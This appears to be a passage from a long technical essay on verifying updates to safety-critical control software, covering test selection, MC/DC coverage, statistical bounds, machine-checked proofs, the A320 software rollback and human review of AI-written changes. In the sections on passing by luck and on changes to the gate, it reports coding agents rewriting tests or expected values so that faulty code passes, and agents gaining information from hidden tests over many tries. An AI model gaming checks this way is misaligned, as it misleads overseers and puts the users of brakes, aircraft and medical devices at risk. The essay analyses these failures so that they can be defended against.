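A program can do much of the work of tracing dependencies, because it can find every line of source code that reads a variable. It usually cannot follow a value sent in a message to another supplier's equipment. It also misses connections that don't run through data, such as two functions that share a memory chip or compete for a pilot's attention. The dependency most likely to escape notice may be outside the software. For example, the maintenance department may have set the actuator's replacement interval years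 ago on the assumption that its commands would stay as smooth as the old filter made them.

### Which tests to repeat

The elevator computer might have 6,000 tests that take two weeks to run. Repeating them all is safest, but a company that changes its software every week doesn't have time, so its engineers must select which tests to repeat. They can follow the traceability links and repeat only the tests attached to affected requirements, perhaps 40 of them. Or they can record which lines each test runs and repeat every test that runs an edited line. After an edit to the filter, this second method would select nearly all 6,000 tests, because the filter runs on every pass round the loop.

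Both methods can miss a test that bypasses the filter. For example, an engineer may have tested the pitching alarm on a recording of the signal filtered with the old α. That test will pass again whatever the new filter does, because it never runs the new filter.

Other tests should fail after the change. The expected first output in the old step test was 0.048, but the new filter gives 0.111, so someone has to update the expected value. After a large edit, dozens of tests may fail at once, and an engineer must decide whether each failure means that the code is wrong or that the test is out of date. A coding agent with permission to update expected values can make every failing test pass, even when the code is wrong.

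### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. At level C, DO-178C calls for tests that run every statement. At level B, the tests must also make each decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Take the pitching alarm. It should sound if the aircraft is airborne (A) and either the pitch rate is too high (B) or the nose is too high (C), which a programmer would write as "A and (B or C)". Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

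| Test | A: airborne | B: pitch rate too high | C: nose too high | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Sounds |
| 2 | False | True | False | Silent |
| 3 | True | False | False | Silent |
| 4 | True | False | True | Sounds |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The outcome changes within each pair, so each condition affects it. A decision with ten conditions typically needs 11 such tests, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024.

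But four tests leave four of the eight combinations untried. An AI system might write "A and (B or C, but not both)" instead. This faulty version gives the right answer in all four tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC on it as well. The alarm fails to sound only in the most dangerous case, when the aircraft is airborne with both its pitch rate and its nose too high. A fifth test with all three conditions true would expose the fault, but MC/DC does not require one.

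Coverage is even weaker evidence about the filter. Its single line contains no decisions, so one test gives 100% coverage whether α is 1/21, 1/9 or 9, even though with α = 9 any error in the estimate would grow eightfold with each reading. Coverage is better at finding code that no test has run, such as an extra line that a coding agent added without being asked.

### Timing and the real computer

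The new filter has a delay of 8 milliseconds only if it takes a reading every millisecond. If an overloaded processor runs it every 2 milliseconds, the delay rises to 16 milliseconds, which exceeds the limit. A test that counts readings instead of milliseconds would still pass.

Changing α doesn't add to the processor's work, but adding a line that discards unusual readings would. Engineers therefore time the software on the real computer. They might run 10 million passes, which takes just under three hours, and record the longest. Suppose two events, such as a burst of messages and a memory check, each slow the processor on one pass in 10,000, and the software exceeds its time limit only when both happen on the same pass. If the events are independent, that happens about once in 100 million passes. The test then has roughly a 10% chance of catching the problem, while an aircraft would experience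 it about once every 28 flying hours.

Engineers can instead calculate an upper limit on the running time from the program and a model of the processor. This does not rely on luck, but it requires an accurate model, which is hard to build for processors where several programs use the same memory at once.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real flight computer to a simulated aircraft, often with a real actuator on the bench. This can reveal problems that tests of the software alone miss, including a wrongly scaled sensor, a late command or a chattering actuator. The result still depends on what the simulation contains. If the simulated gyroscope produces no noise, the outputs of the old and new filters will look equally smooth.

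Even realistic random noise could mislead the engineers. The 55% increase in noise assumes that each reading's error is independent of the last, but errors from engine vibration are correlated. If the airframe shakes the gyroscope 40 times a second, the old filter lets through about 19% of the vibration and the new one about 43%. A rig on a laboratory floor has no engines, so its engineers would see this difference only if somebody had measured the vibration in flight and added it to the simulation.

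### Three billion hours

Testing also has a limit that no improvement in the tests can remove. Aviation's target for a catastrophic failure of a flight control function is no more than one in a billion per hour, as Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, explain. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

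e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 hours without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one per 333 hours. To show a rate below one per billion hours with the same confidence, they would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take one test rig, running continuously, about 342,000 years. It would take a fleet of 10,000 aircraft, carrying passengers ten hours a day, about 82 years.

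Frequent updates make this worse, because flight hours count only for the software version in use at the time. If the same fleet received new elevator software every week, each version would collect 700,000 hours. Even with no failures, those hours would support a bound of only about one failure in 233,000 hours, more than 4,000 times weaker than the target. Engineers can count hours from earlier versions only by arguing that the change did not affect the failures in question, and that argument depends on the change impact analysis.

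DO-178C does not require developers to measure a failure rate for software. The standard is sometimes criticised for this, but at level A the acceptable rate is so low that measuring it is hardly practical. Aviation's numerical threshold applies to the aircraft's function, and nobody verifies the software's share of it by counting failures. Aviation is therefore a weak precedent for Levy and Perl, who cite it as proof that regulators can set verifiable numerical thresholds for complex systems and want AI regulators to do the same.

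Their proposal is more useful for less demanding targets. A regulator would set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs, and a statistical tool called RoMA would estimate how often a neural network fails within that range. RoMA adds small random disturbances to an input and each time records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It fits a bell curve to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate the chance of an error. On 300-neuron collision-avoidance networks, its estimates came within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes.

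The curve lets the tool estimate errors rarer than any it has observed, but those estimates are only as accurate as the curve. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow such a curve and that the result depends on how the tester samples inputs. An extension of the method averages over many inputs and uses a standard inequality to bound the error of that average. At 95% confidence, this takes about 15,000 inputs for a margin of one percentage point, and 1.5 billion billion for a margin of one in a billion.

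### Ten small losses

Several updates can each pass a reasonable test and still do serious damage together. Suppose a hospital monitor detects 95% of episodes in which a patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer retrains the model ten times and lets each version's detection rate fall up to one percentage point below its predecessor's, perhaps in exchange for fewer false alarms. If every version uses the full allowance, the tenth detects only 85% of episodes and misses three times as many as the original.

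Comparing each update with the original version stops the decline at 94%. The FDA's example of an intensive-care monitor uses this comparison. But if it is the only check and the third update raises detection to 98%, the fourth could fall back to 94% and still pass, so patients would lose the improvement. A second comparison with the previous version would catch that.

The wording of the acceptance criterion matters as much as the choice of baseline. A manufacturer might require only that a test show no statistically significant decline. With 200 real episodes in the test set, chance shifts the measured rate by about 1.5 points, so the test would often miss a one-point loss. This criterion favors a careless company that runs a small test, because a smaller test is less likely to detect a decline.

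In the FDA's example, the manufacturer must show statistically that detection is within the permitted margin, so a version that is good enough can still fail if the test is too small. If a new version detects 95% of episodes, the same as the original, the manufacturer needs about 2,900 real episodes to have an 80% chance of showing that it detects at least 94%. Hospitals may take months to record that many, which limits how often the manufacturer can update the monitor, even if it can retrain the model quickly.

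### Passing by luck

Coding agents create a different statistical problem because they can try again so cheaply. Say a set of tests wrongly passes 1% of unsafe filters. For one candidate, a company might accept that risk. If an agent submits 200 unsafe candidates and each has an independent 1% chance, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

This can happen without anyone cheating if the agent keeps trying until something passes, which is how companies normally use it.

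The risk that the installed version is unsafe also depends on how many safe candidates the agent produces. If it makes ten safe filters alongside the 200 unsafe ones, and nine of the safe filters and two of the unsafe ones pass the tests, an engineer who picked one of the 11 passing filters at random would have an 18% chance of picking an unsafe one. This is true even though the tests reject 99% of unsafe filters.

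One remedy is to keep a second set of tests hidden from the agent. The agent works against the visible set, and the company then runs one chosen candidate, once, against the hidden set. If the hidden tests also wrongly pass 1% of unsafe filters, and their mistakes are unrelated to those of the visible tests, the chance that an unsafe filter passes both sets falls below 1%. But the mistakes may well be related. For example, if neither set includes a sudden jump in the signal, a filter that ignores sudden jumps will pass both.

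Hidden tests also become less useful over time, because each verdict gives the agent, or the engineer directing it, a little information about what the tests contain. After 200 verdicts, the tests are effectively no longer hidden. Withholding the details of each failure, as Kirchner and Knoll recommend for their car-code pipeline, slows the leak but does not stop it, so the company eventually has to write new tests.

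The company can also limit the number of attempts. If its tests wrongly pass 1% of unsafe filters, the chance that at least one of five unsafe candidates passes is just under 5%. To allow 200 candidates at the same risk, the company would need tests that wrongly pass only about one unsafe filter in 3,900. Under either rule, the company must count every attempt, including abandoned ones. The release file for the winning filter would normally show one clean set of results, so an assessor could not tell from it whether the filter was the agent's first attempt or its two-hundredth.

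### What a proof adds

Repeated attempts are much less of a problem for a machine-checked proof, because a sound proof checker never accepts a false proof, even if an agent tries 200 times.

The filter has a property that is easy to prove. Its rule can be rewritten as

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × new reading

This is a weighted average, so the result always lies between the old estimate and the new reading. If the first estimate and all the readings are between −30 and 30 degrees per second, every later estimate is too. This argument covers every possible sequence of readings, which no set of tests could do. It holds for any α between 0 and 1, so engineers do not have to repeat it when α changes from 1/21 to 1/9.

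However, the argument assumes exact arithmetic, and computers round their results. If the software stores the pitch rate in whole units and drops fractions, the old filter's output stops changing once it is within 20 units of the true value, because one twenty-first of the remaining difference rounds to zero. The new filter's output stops changing within 8 units. A proof about the real program has to account for details like this.

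DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants replace some reviews and tests with proofs. The method must be sound, and the applicant must justify each assumption behind it. Where proof replaces testing, the applicant cannot measure structural coverage in the usual way, because a proof does not run the code. The applicant must instead show that the requirements are complete and that the code contains no unintended data flows or unreachable parts. Some tests on the real computer are still necessary, because a proof about a program does not establish that the processor will run it correctly.

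AI systems have made proofs easier to obtain. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FORGE, a system in which Claude Opus 4.8 writes a controller in Java from a list of requirements. Other programs extract a mathematical model from the code and pass it to three checkers. The first tests each change of operating mode against its stated conditions, the second searches for states in which the controller would freeze or loop forever, and the third proves that every mode has some permitted next step. When a check fails, FORGE turns the failure into an instruction and Claude revises the code.

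The researchers tried this on a small ground robot, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle and a robot that looks for chemical leaks. The programs were short, at 221 to 618 lines.

| Feedback given to the model | Runs | Runs that passed all three checkers |
|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt only | 30 | 0 |
| Compilation and model-extraction errors only | 15 | 0 |
| The same errors plus failed proofs | 15 | 15 |

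With full feedback, every run succeeded within two or three rounds, and the automated checks took less than 15 minutes per run. The first row partly measures ordinary programming errors, because all ten single attempts at the chemical detector failed to compile. The middle row is the most informative because the code compiled and the model extraction worked, yet at least one proof still failed every time.

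Not every failed proof was a dangerous fault. All ten single attempts at the ground robot contained a variable name that clashed with a reserved word in the checking tools. In the chemical detector, one checker flagged a final mode in which the robot had nothing left to do. Wei and colleagues call this benign in the Java program, and the model fixed it by adding an instruction to stay in that mode. FORGE shows that an AI system can revise code to pass formal checks, but the number of failed proofs is a poor guide to how many accidents the checks would prevent.

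A proof also covers only what the specification contains. A filter that always outputs zero satisfies the proven property, because zero lies between −30 and 30. An agent with 200 attempts may be unable to get a false proof accepted, but it may well find code that satisfies the written property and is useless or dangerous in some other way. In an extreme case early on, the researchers' own software generated properties that consisted of the word "true", and the checkers accepted them at once without proving anything. The researchers rewrote the properties and added a separate check for empty ones.

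FORGE also relies on two assumptions that its proofs do not cover. Wei and colleagues wrote the detailed requirements themselves, and a mistake in them would pass every check. They also have no proof that the extracted model means the same as the Java code. They describe the result as evidence for a human engineer to review, "not evidence to be trusted unexamined". This is hard to reconcile with one of FORGE's selling points, that developers never have to read the formal models, because someone has to read at least the properties to know what the checkers have proved.

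### The A320 rollback

The pitch-down that led airlines to remove certified elevator software in November 2025 happened to a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US accident records. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigators, BEA, says the drop lasted four or five seconds and probably occurred while control was switching between the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers.

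On 28 November, Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) warned airlines that one type of computer was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. Earlier versions were not affected. EASA and the FAA made a return to version L103+ compulsory the same day, and Airbus expected the change to take three hours. By 1 December, fewer than 100 affected aircraft still needed it, according to Airbus (2025). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) applied to 2,007 American aircraft, but only about 550 had a configuration that might require work.

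The cause remains uncertain, despite the quick response. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2026), issued in July, still called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". Passengers who sued JetBlue and Airbus dispute the radiation theory and allege that JetBlue knew of a fault that recurred when control passed from one computer to another, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. Both explanations could be partly right, since corrupted data might trigger a switch between computers.

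New software can make an aircraft more sensitive to radiation. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in memory, and the effect depends on what the software stores there. If the filter stores α = 1/9 as an ordinary 32-bit number, a flip in the last bit changes it by less than a hundred-millionth, but a flip in one particular bit turns it into a number with 38 digits. A corrupted α remains until something rewrites it. A flip in the stored estimate usually does less harm, because each new reading dilutes the error, which halves in about 14 readings with the old filter and 6 with the new one.

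Designers protect against corrupted data mainly by having several channels do the same calculation and compare results. Software can add another layer of protection. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) gives the example of the A380's landing gear, where the software kept three copies of all critical data and could restore a corrupted one. Daniels, who worked on the landing gear and helped write DO-178C, suspects that L104 added a function that lacked this kind of protection and that the other channels did not cross-check, but he says he is guessing. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, suggested that L104 might contain a new action triggered by data that radiation could corrupt, but he also remained puzzled.

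If either is right, the usual regression evidence could easily have missed the fault. An impact analysis that follows data from one function to the next does not cover bits flipped by particles from space. Ground tests also reproduce flight conditions poorly, because these particles are a few hundred times more common at cruising altitude. Engineers can look for such faults by deliberately flipping bits while the software runs, but they must first realise that the new version needs this test.

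Airbus had designed the update to protect against in-flight loss of control, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*, so rolling back to L103+ presumably removed that protection. Airlines also had to amend their flight manuals to match the older software. Reverting was still much quicker than designing and certifying a repair, and such rollbacks are not rare. Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing* describes Boeing doing the same with flight-management software that airlines refused to use because of an identified risk.

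### Updating a safety case by the difference

The safety case for an aircraft's elevator computer may run to thousands of pages, so when one coefficient changes, companies want to revise only the parts that the change affects. A safety case is structured as a tree, with a claim such as "the elevator will not move without a command" at the top. Narrower claims support it, and test reports and proofs support those. Engineers mark each piece of evidence that used the old value of the coefficient, then work upwards and check whether each claim still holds.

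Software can keep these links up to date. FORGE already records which requirement each part of the code serves, and Wei and colleagues propose connecting those records to a safety case so that a reviewer can go directly from a claim to its proof. For the filter, the reviewer could examine perhaps a dozen affected claims instead of several thousand. People are more likely to read a dozen claims carefully, so the method might improve the review as well as speed it up.

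But a review of the differences can find only problems connected to something already in the tree. If the original safety case omitted actuator wear or radiation, no branch will be marked. Mistakes also accumulate. If each analysis has a 2% chance of overlooking an important effect, the chance of at least one oversight after 50 weekly updates is 64%, and every later review will start from the flawed version.

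*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a draft from the company Wybe Labs, applies the idea of differences to robots already at work. It treats the behaviour that a certifier has approved as a region, and defines compliance as the distance between the robot's current state and that region. The robot may continue while the distance is zero or within a set tolerance. If the distance grows too large, the operator must restrict, re-examine or stop the robot. If the surroundings have changed instead, the robot needs a new certification, because the old region no longer describes the conditions in which it works.

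This distinction matters because an unchanged filter can become unsafe when an airline fits engines that vibrate differently. Eide and Holt also judge a robot by its worst confirmed behaviour instead of its average, so one collision still counts after a thousand good days. They concede that nobody can compute the distance as a single number. In practice, an operator would monitor several indirect measurements and infer the distance from them.

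A more basic difficulty is that a small distance can still mean a large danger. The faulty alarm differs from the correct one in only one of eight combinations of inputs, and a monitor might never record that combination before an accident. ARC-2 would also have been little help with the A320, because L104 was itself an approved version, and an aircraft running it could have matched its certified behaviour exactly until its nose dropped.

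ARC-2 allows the approved region to move after each recertification, which could bring back the problem of ten small losses. Eide and Holt partly guard against this by requiring every confirmed failure that prompted a recertification to become a test for the new version. These tests stop known failures from returning, but a robot could still become slightly worse at everything. A company that updates its safety case by differences could prevent this by keeping the original version as a second, fixed reference.

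It could also repeat the full analysis at intervals. With the same 2% chance of an oversight per update, a complete review after every tenth update would keep the chance of an undetected mistake below about 18%, if the reviewers found everything that earlier reviews had missed. They would have to start from the aircraft and its hazards, because if they started from the existing tree, they would probably overlook the same missing branches.

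## Where human approval should sit

Reviewing only what has changed saves engineers' time, but a company must still decide what they should study instead. People can approve each code change, the requirements and hazard analysis behind it, the change plan and its acceptance criteria, the release to the first few units, or the later expansion to the whole fleet. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual terms for kinds of human oversight. A person is "in the loop" when approving each decision, "on the loop" when monitoring and stepping in on exceptions, and "over the loop" when setting objectives and reviewing overall performance.

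### Five places for a decision

| Decision | What a person can judge | What they would miss | What they can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each code change | Whether the edit meets its requirement and adds nothing else | Effects outside the edited function, and small losses over many edits | Everything, because no product runs the code yet |
| Requirements and hazard analysis | Whether the product should behave this way, and how bad a failure would be | Whether the code does what the requirement says | Everything before release, though a late correction means repeating design work and tests |
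| Change plan and acceptance criteria | Which changes to allow, and how good a version must be | A version that meets every criterion but is dangerous for a reason nobody listed | The plan, until products run versions approved under it |
| Release to the first units | Whether the evidence is good enough to expose a few users | Rare faults, and conditions absent from the tests | The software on those units, but not any injury |
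| Expansion to the fleet | How the first units have performed in use | Conditions that the first units never met | The software, more slowly, but not any injury |

A code reviewer looking at the wheel-speed filter can see that α is now 1/9. The hazard analyst can ask what a false dip in wheel speed would do to a car braking hard. Whoever sets the acceptance criteria decides how many false brake releases are tolerable in a million stops. That decision is best made before anyone favours a particular filter.

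A trial on a few cars is much more likely to reveal common faults than rare ones. Suppose the new filter causes a brake fault about once every 10,000 days of driving. A two-week trial on 100 cars would give the carmaker 1,400 car-days and a 13% chance of seeing the fault. In a fleet of 100,000 cars, the same fault would occur about ten times a day. The carmaker would need about 30,000 car-days, or 1,000 cars for a month, to have a 95% chance of seeing it before expanding to the whole fleet.

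*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that an absence of recorded harm may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance. The person who approves the expansion should therefore ask how far the first cars were driven, and in what weather, before accepting a clean record.

Rolling back an update restores only the software. Gong and colleagues give the example of a power grid, where reverting an unsafe control policy cannot reverse a cascade of failures already under way. Similarly, rolling back a drug pump's software cannot remove a drug already delivered to the patient.

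### The argument for moving approval away from single changes

Suppose an AI system proposes 40 changes a day to a brake controller, and an engineer needs two hours to study each one properly. Studying them all takes 80 hours, which would occupy ten full-time reviewers. The case for moving human approval elsewhere goes like this:

1. Somebody must be answerable for the software that a controller runs.
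2. People are answerable only if they have grounds for approving the software and the power to refuse it.
3. Having grounds takes time and understanding.
4. AI systems can propose more changes than people have time to study.
5. A signature on every change therefore cannot make anyone answerable, so people should approve things that change less often, such as requirements and acceptance criteria.

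One objection to the first premise is that the manufacturer is already legally responsible, whether or not any employee understood the change. But a company can notice a dangerous filter only through its staff. Naming one of them gives that person a reason to check the change and lets investigators know whom to ask. Programmers also seem to care who is responsible. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 29.3% cited unclear ownership as a reason to pause their review of an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for human-written changes.

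The second premise rules out the easy solution of naming somebody to take the blame whatever happens. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says responsibility can be attributed only if the system's behaviour can be traced to a human who understood it and could influence it. A scapegoat meets neither requirement. People who would risk their jobs by refusing a change, a danger that members of Boeing's certification unit faced, may understand it perfectly and still sign against their own judgement.

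The third premise is true, but it doesn't follow that the approver must read the code. A pilot has good reason to trust an engine that a mechanic has inspected. Likewise, an engineer can have good reason to approve a filter after reading a proof or test results, if the engineer knows what the proof assumes and what the tests leave out. This supports moving approval to the acceptance criteria, because someone who understands them thoroughly can rely on them for many changes.

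### How well people review an AI system's work

Time and understanding may still not be enough, because people tend to accept what a machine tells them, which is called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that, in settings such as aviation, this bias leads people to overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag and to act on its bad advice.

The effect can be large even among trained professionals. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for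 diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The drop was presumably larger on the three cases with errors, since the group's score also includes three cases with sound recommendations.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Reviewers of a coding agent that has been right for months would have had far longer to come to trust it.

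The design of a review task also affects how well people do it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction meant extra work. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonus payments had no consistent effect. Many code-review tools likewise make rejecting a change more work than approving it, because approval takes one click and rejection takes an explanation. A company could remove this imbalance by requiring a written reason for approval too.

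The evidence for automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Where experts did work that matched their jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. A brake engineer reviewing brake code is closer to those experts than to an online worker. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check, and that the AI system's explanations do not reliably help.

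Difficulty has a similar effect in code review. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 participants were asked to accept or reject a proposed revision. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Labelling the revision as human or AI work made no statistically supported difference.

Labelling code as AI-generated can make reviewers spend longer on it without inspecting it more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Humans had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants spent up to 60% longer on the labelled passages, yet their eye movements showed no finer inspection. The researchers did not measure how many faults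 participants found.

Fourteen of the 32 also used the prompt shown with the label, and some checked the code against it as if it were a requirement. This would be a mistake for the pitch-rate filter, because an engineer may have asked the AI system only to "make the filter faster", which leaves out the limit on noise.

An author's seniority can bias a reviewer more than a label saying the author used AI. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code. Saying that the author had used AI did not measurably change their ratings, though some may not have noticed the statement. The engineers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the author was given a junior title instead of a very senior one. A company could reduce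 this bias by hiding the rank of the person submitting a change. Some participants left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment.

Giving the human reviewer an AI-written review does not solve the problem. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied 72 reviews by 29 developers. Those who started from a ChatGPT review mostly looked at the code it flagged and kept 89% of the issues it raised, but they did not find a larger number of serious faults than developers who worked alone. The ChatGPT model in the study is now obsolete. However, the researchers also imitated a perfect AI reviewer by giving some developers a list of every fault planted in the code, and these developers saved no time either, because they had to check each comment against the code.

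Reviewers describe themselves as stricter than these results suggest. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change if some doubt remained, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. But *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 AI-written changes on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, had received no review. People took part in reviewing only about 16%.

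In projects that received both AI-written and human-written changes, people reviewed about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones, so the low review rate may not be due to AI authorship. About 26% of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on human-written changes.

None of these researchers tested engineers reviewing controller code under DO-178C or ISO 26262, so a carmaker cannot use their figures to estimate how many faults its own reviewers miss. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and ways of failing need direct evaluation. A carmaker could measure its reviewers' effectiveness by planting known faults in changes awaiting review, then removing them all before release. If the reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted faults,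 their estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a margin of roughly 11 points either way.

### Can the company cap the volume?

The fourth premise is about what AI systems can propose, but a company decides how many proposals to consider. With two reviewers, it could consider eight a day and discard or postpone the rest. This reply is strong for brakes and elevators, where nobody needs 40 new versions a day. Many of an agent's proposals are also drafts. A reviewer needs to study only the version the company intends to use, as long as the reviewer knows how many attempts came before it.

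The cap should apply to reviewers' hours instead of the number of changes. If engineers may submit only eight changes a day, they will be tempted to combine several small edits into one large one, which is harder to review. Urgent repairs should go to the front of the queue, because an unrepaired brake defect may be more dangerous than a hurried review. A large carmaker could also afford to hire the ten reviewers, but it would need ten more if the agent's output doubled.

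Defenders of line-by-line review also reply that reading code exposes mistakes in the requirements themselves. An engineer reading the code for the pitch-rate filter might notice how slowly it registers a sudden jump, and ask whether the limit on "delay" was meant to cover such jumps. Someone who approves only the acceptance criteria sees that the filter passed the delay test and has no reason to ask.

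This reply is right, but the value of review depends on who reads the code. As Zietsman's swapped fuel reserves showed, a reviewer who lacks the relevant outside facts can miss an error however long they look. Reviewers also mostly find less serious problems. Tufano and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 77% of the issues found in code review concerned how easy the code was to maintain, and 23% concerned what it did.

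Reviewing a random sample of changes would preserve part of the benefit of reviewing them all. Suppose 30 changes depend on the same badly worded requirement, and an engineer reads one change in ten, chosen at random, and notices the problem half the time. The engineer then has a 79% chance of catching it. If only one change depends on the requirement, the chance is 5%, so a requirement that affects few changes needs its own review.

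Sampling also keeps engineers in practice. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that hospitals must maintain pathologists' skill in reading tissue even when AI systems do more of the reading, because pathologists can't oversee work they no longer understand. Engineers who stopped reading filters would probably get worse at setting limits for them.

The argument justifies having people spend more of their time on requirements, hazards and acceptance criteria, where one good decision affects every later version, but it does not justify removing them from individual changes altogether. They should still read any change that restructures the code or takes a parameter outside its tested range. For edits within that range, reviewing a sample may be enough, although DO-178C's rules on independent checking generally don't allow sampling for level A software.

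### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

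These duties fit the second and third premises well because they give overseers the means to understand and the power to refuse. But awareness of automation bias is weak protection by itself. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had been taught to evaluate AI output critically, and many still followed bad recommendations.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns oversight of a system in use, so it doesn't settle who must approve updates. Suppose an infusion pump uses a neural network to detect blockages. A nurse who can silence its alarm and stop the pump may provide the oversight that Article 14 requires, but the nurse has no say in whether the manufacturer installs a retrained network. If the Act's rules on substantial modification do not require a new conformity assessment, the Act names nobody who must approve that version. Providers must have a quality system that covers modifications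 and assigns responsibilities, but they can decide who approves each update.

Article 14 also does not cover every AI-written change. If a coding agent edits the pump's ordinary pressure filter, the edit falls under medical device law instead, because the filter still contains no AI model and writing code is not among the Act's listed high-risk uses.

Oversight during use is also a poor substitute for approval when a controller acts many times a second. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends using automatic protection for fast physical hazards, because people react too slowly, and leaving people the ambiguous or high-consequence decisions that allow enough time. It adds that an emergency button provides little protection if the operator lacks the information, training, access or time to use it. Approving an update usually does allow enough time, which is a good reason to have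 a person do it.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* points out that the Act requires monitoring and traceability but does not specify how to divide responsibility when a person and an AI system reach a harmful decision together.

### Changes to the gate

If people approve fewer individual changes, more depends on the gate, meaning the tests, acceptance criteria, run-time monitors and approval rules that decide which changes get through. A mistake in the gate affects every later version, not just one. If an AI system produces 20 unsafe changes a year and the tests wrongly pass 1% of them, one gets through every five years on average. If somebody loosens a threshold so that the tests pass 5%, one gets through every year.

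Such an edit is also hard to notice, because a weakened test produces no failures. Developers have caught coding agents rewriting tests so that faulty code would pass. An agent can do this without intending harm. If its task is to make the tests pass, changing them may be the quickest way to finish.

Gong and colleagues want the authority to approve lasting changes kept separate from the ability to propose them. When a change affects the evaluator or the update procedure, they also require that the proposed update be unable to modify or replace the approving authority. Using a second AI system as the approver does not guarantee this separation, because both systems may share the same blind spots.

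For the wheel-speed filter, a company could apply the principle as follows:

- The coding agent can read the visible tests but has no permission to change any tests, thresholds or monitor code.
- If the agent suggests a change to a test, an engineer submits it separately from any change to the filter.
- Two people must approve it, and one of them must work outside the project.
- Before they sign, engineers run previously rejected filters through the new tests and explain every one that now passes.

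The last step requires the company to keep the proposals it rejects. Gong and colleagues also recommend this, for the related reason that a selection process can favour risk without anyone noticing. In their example, an AI system makes two equally likely proposals, one with a 10% rate of harmful actions and the other with 30%, for an average of 20%. A gate that always picks the second raises the rate to 30%, but an auditor who sees only the accepted proposals cannot tell that a safer one was available.

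Tests often change for good reasons. A new α, for instance, changes the expected outputs of the step test. Requiring a senior signature for every such correction would only move the approval queue. The company can avoid this by separating expected values from limits. An engineer can calculate the new expected values from the approved requirement, so an ordinary independent check is enough. No calculation can show that the noise limit should be looser, so changing it needs the higher approval.

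Somebody must also approve changes to the approval process, and changes to how those changes are approved. The chain has to end with people whom the project cannot overrule. Regulators already partly fill this role. The FDA must normally authorise a looser acceptance criterion in a change control plan, and type-approval authorities certify carmakers' update procedures.

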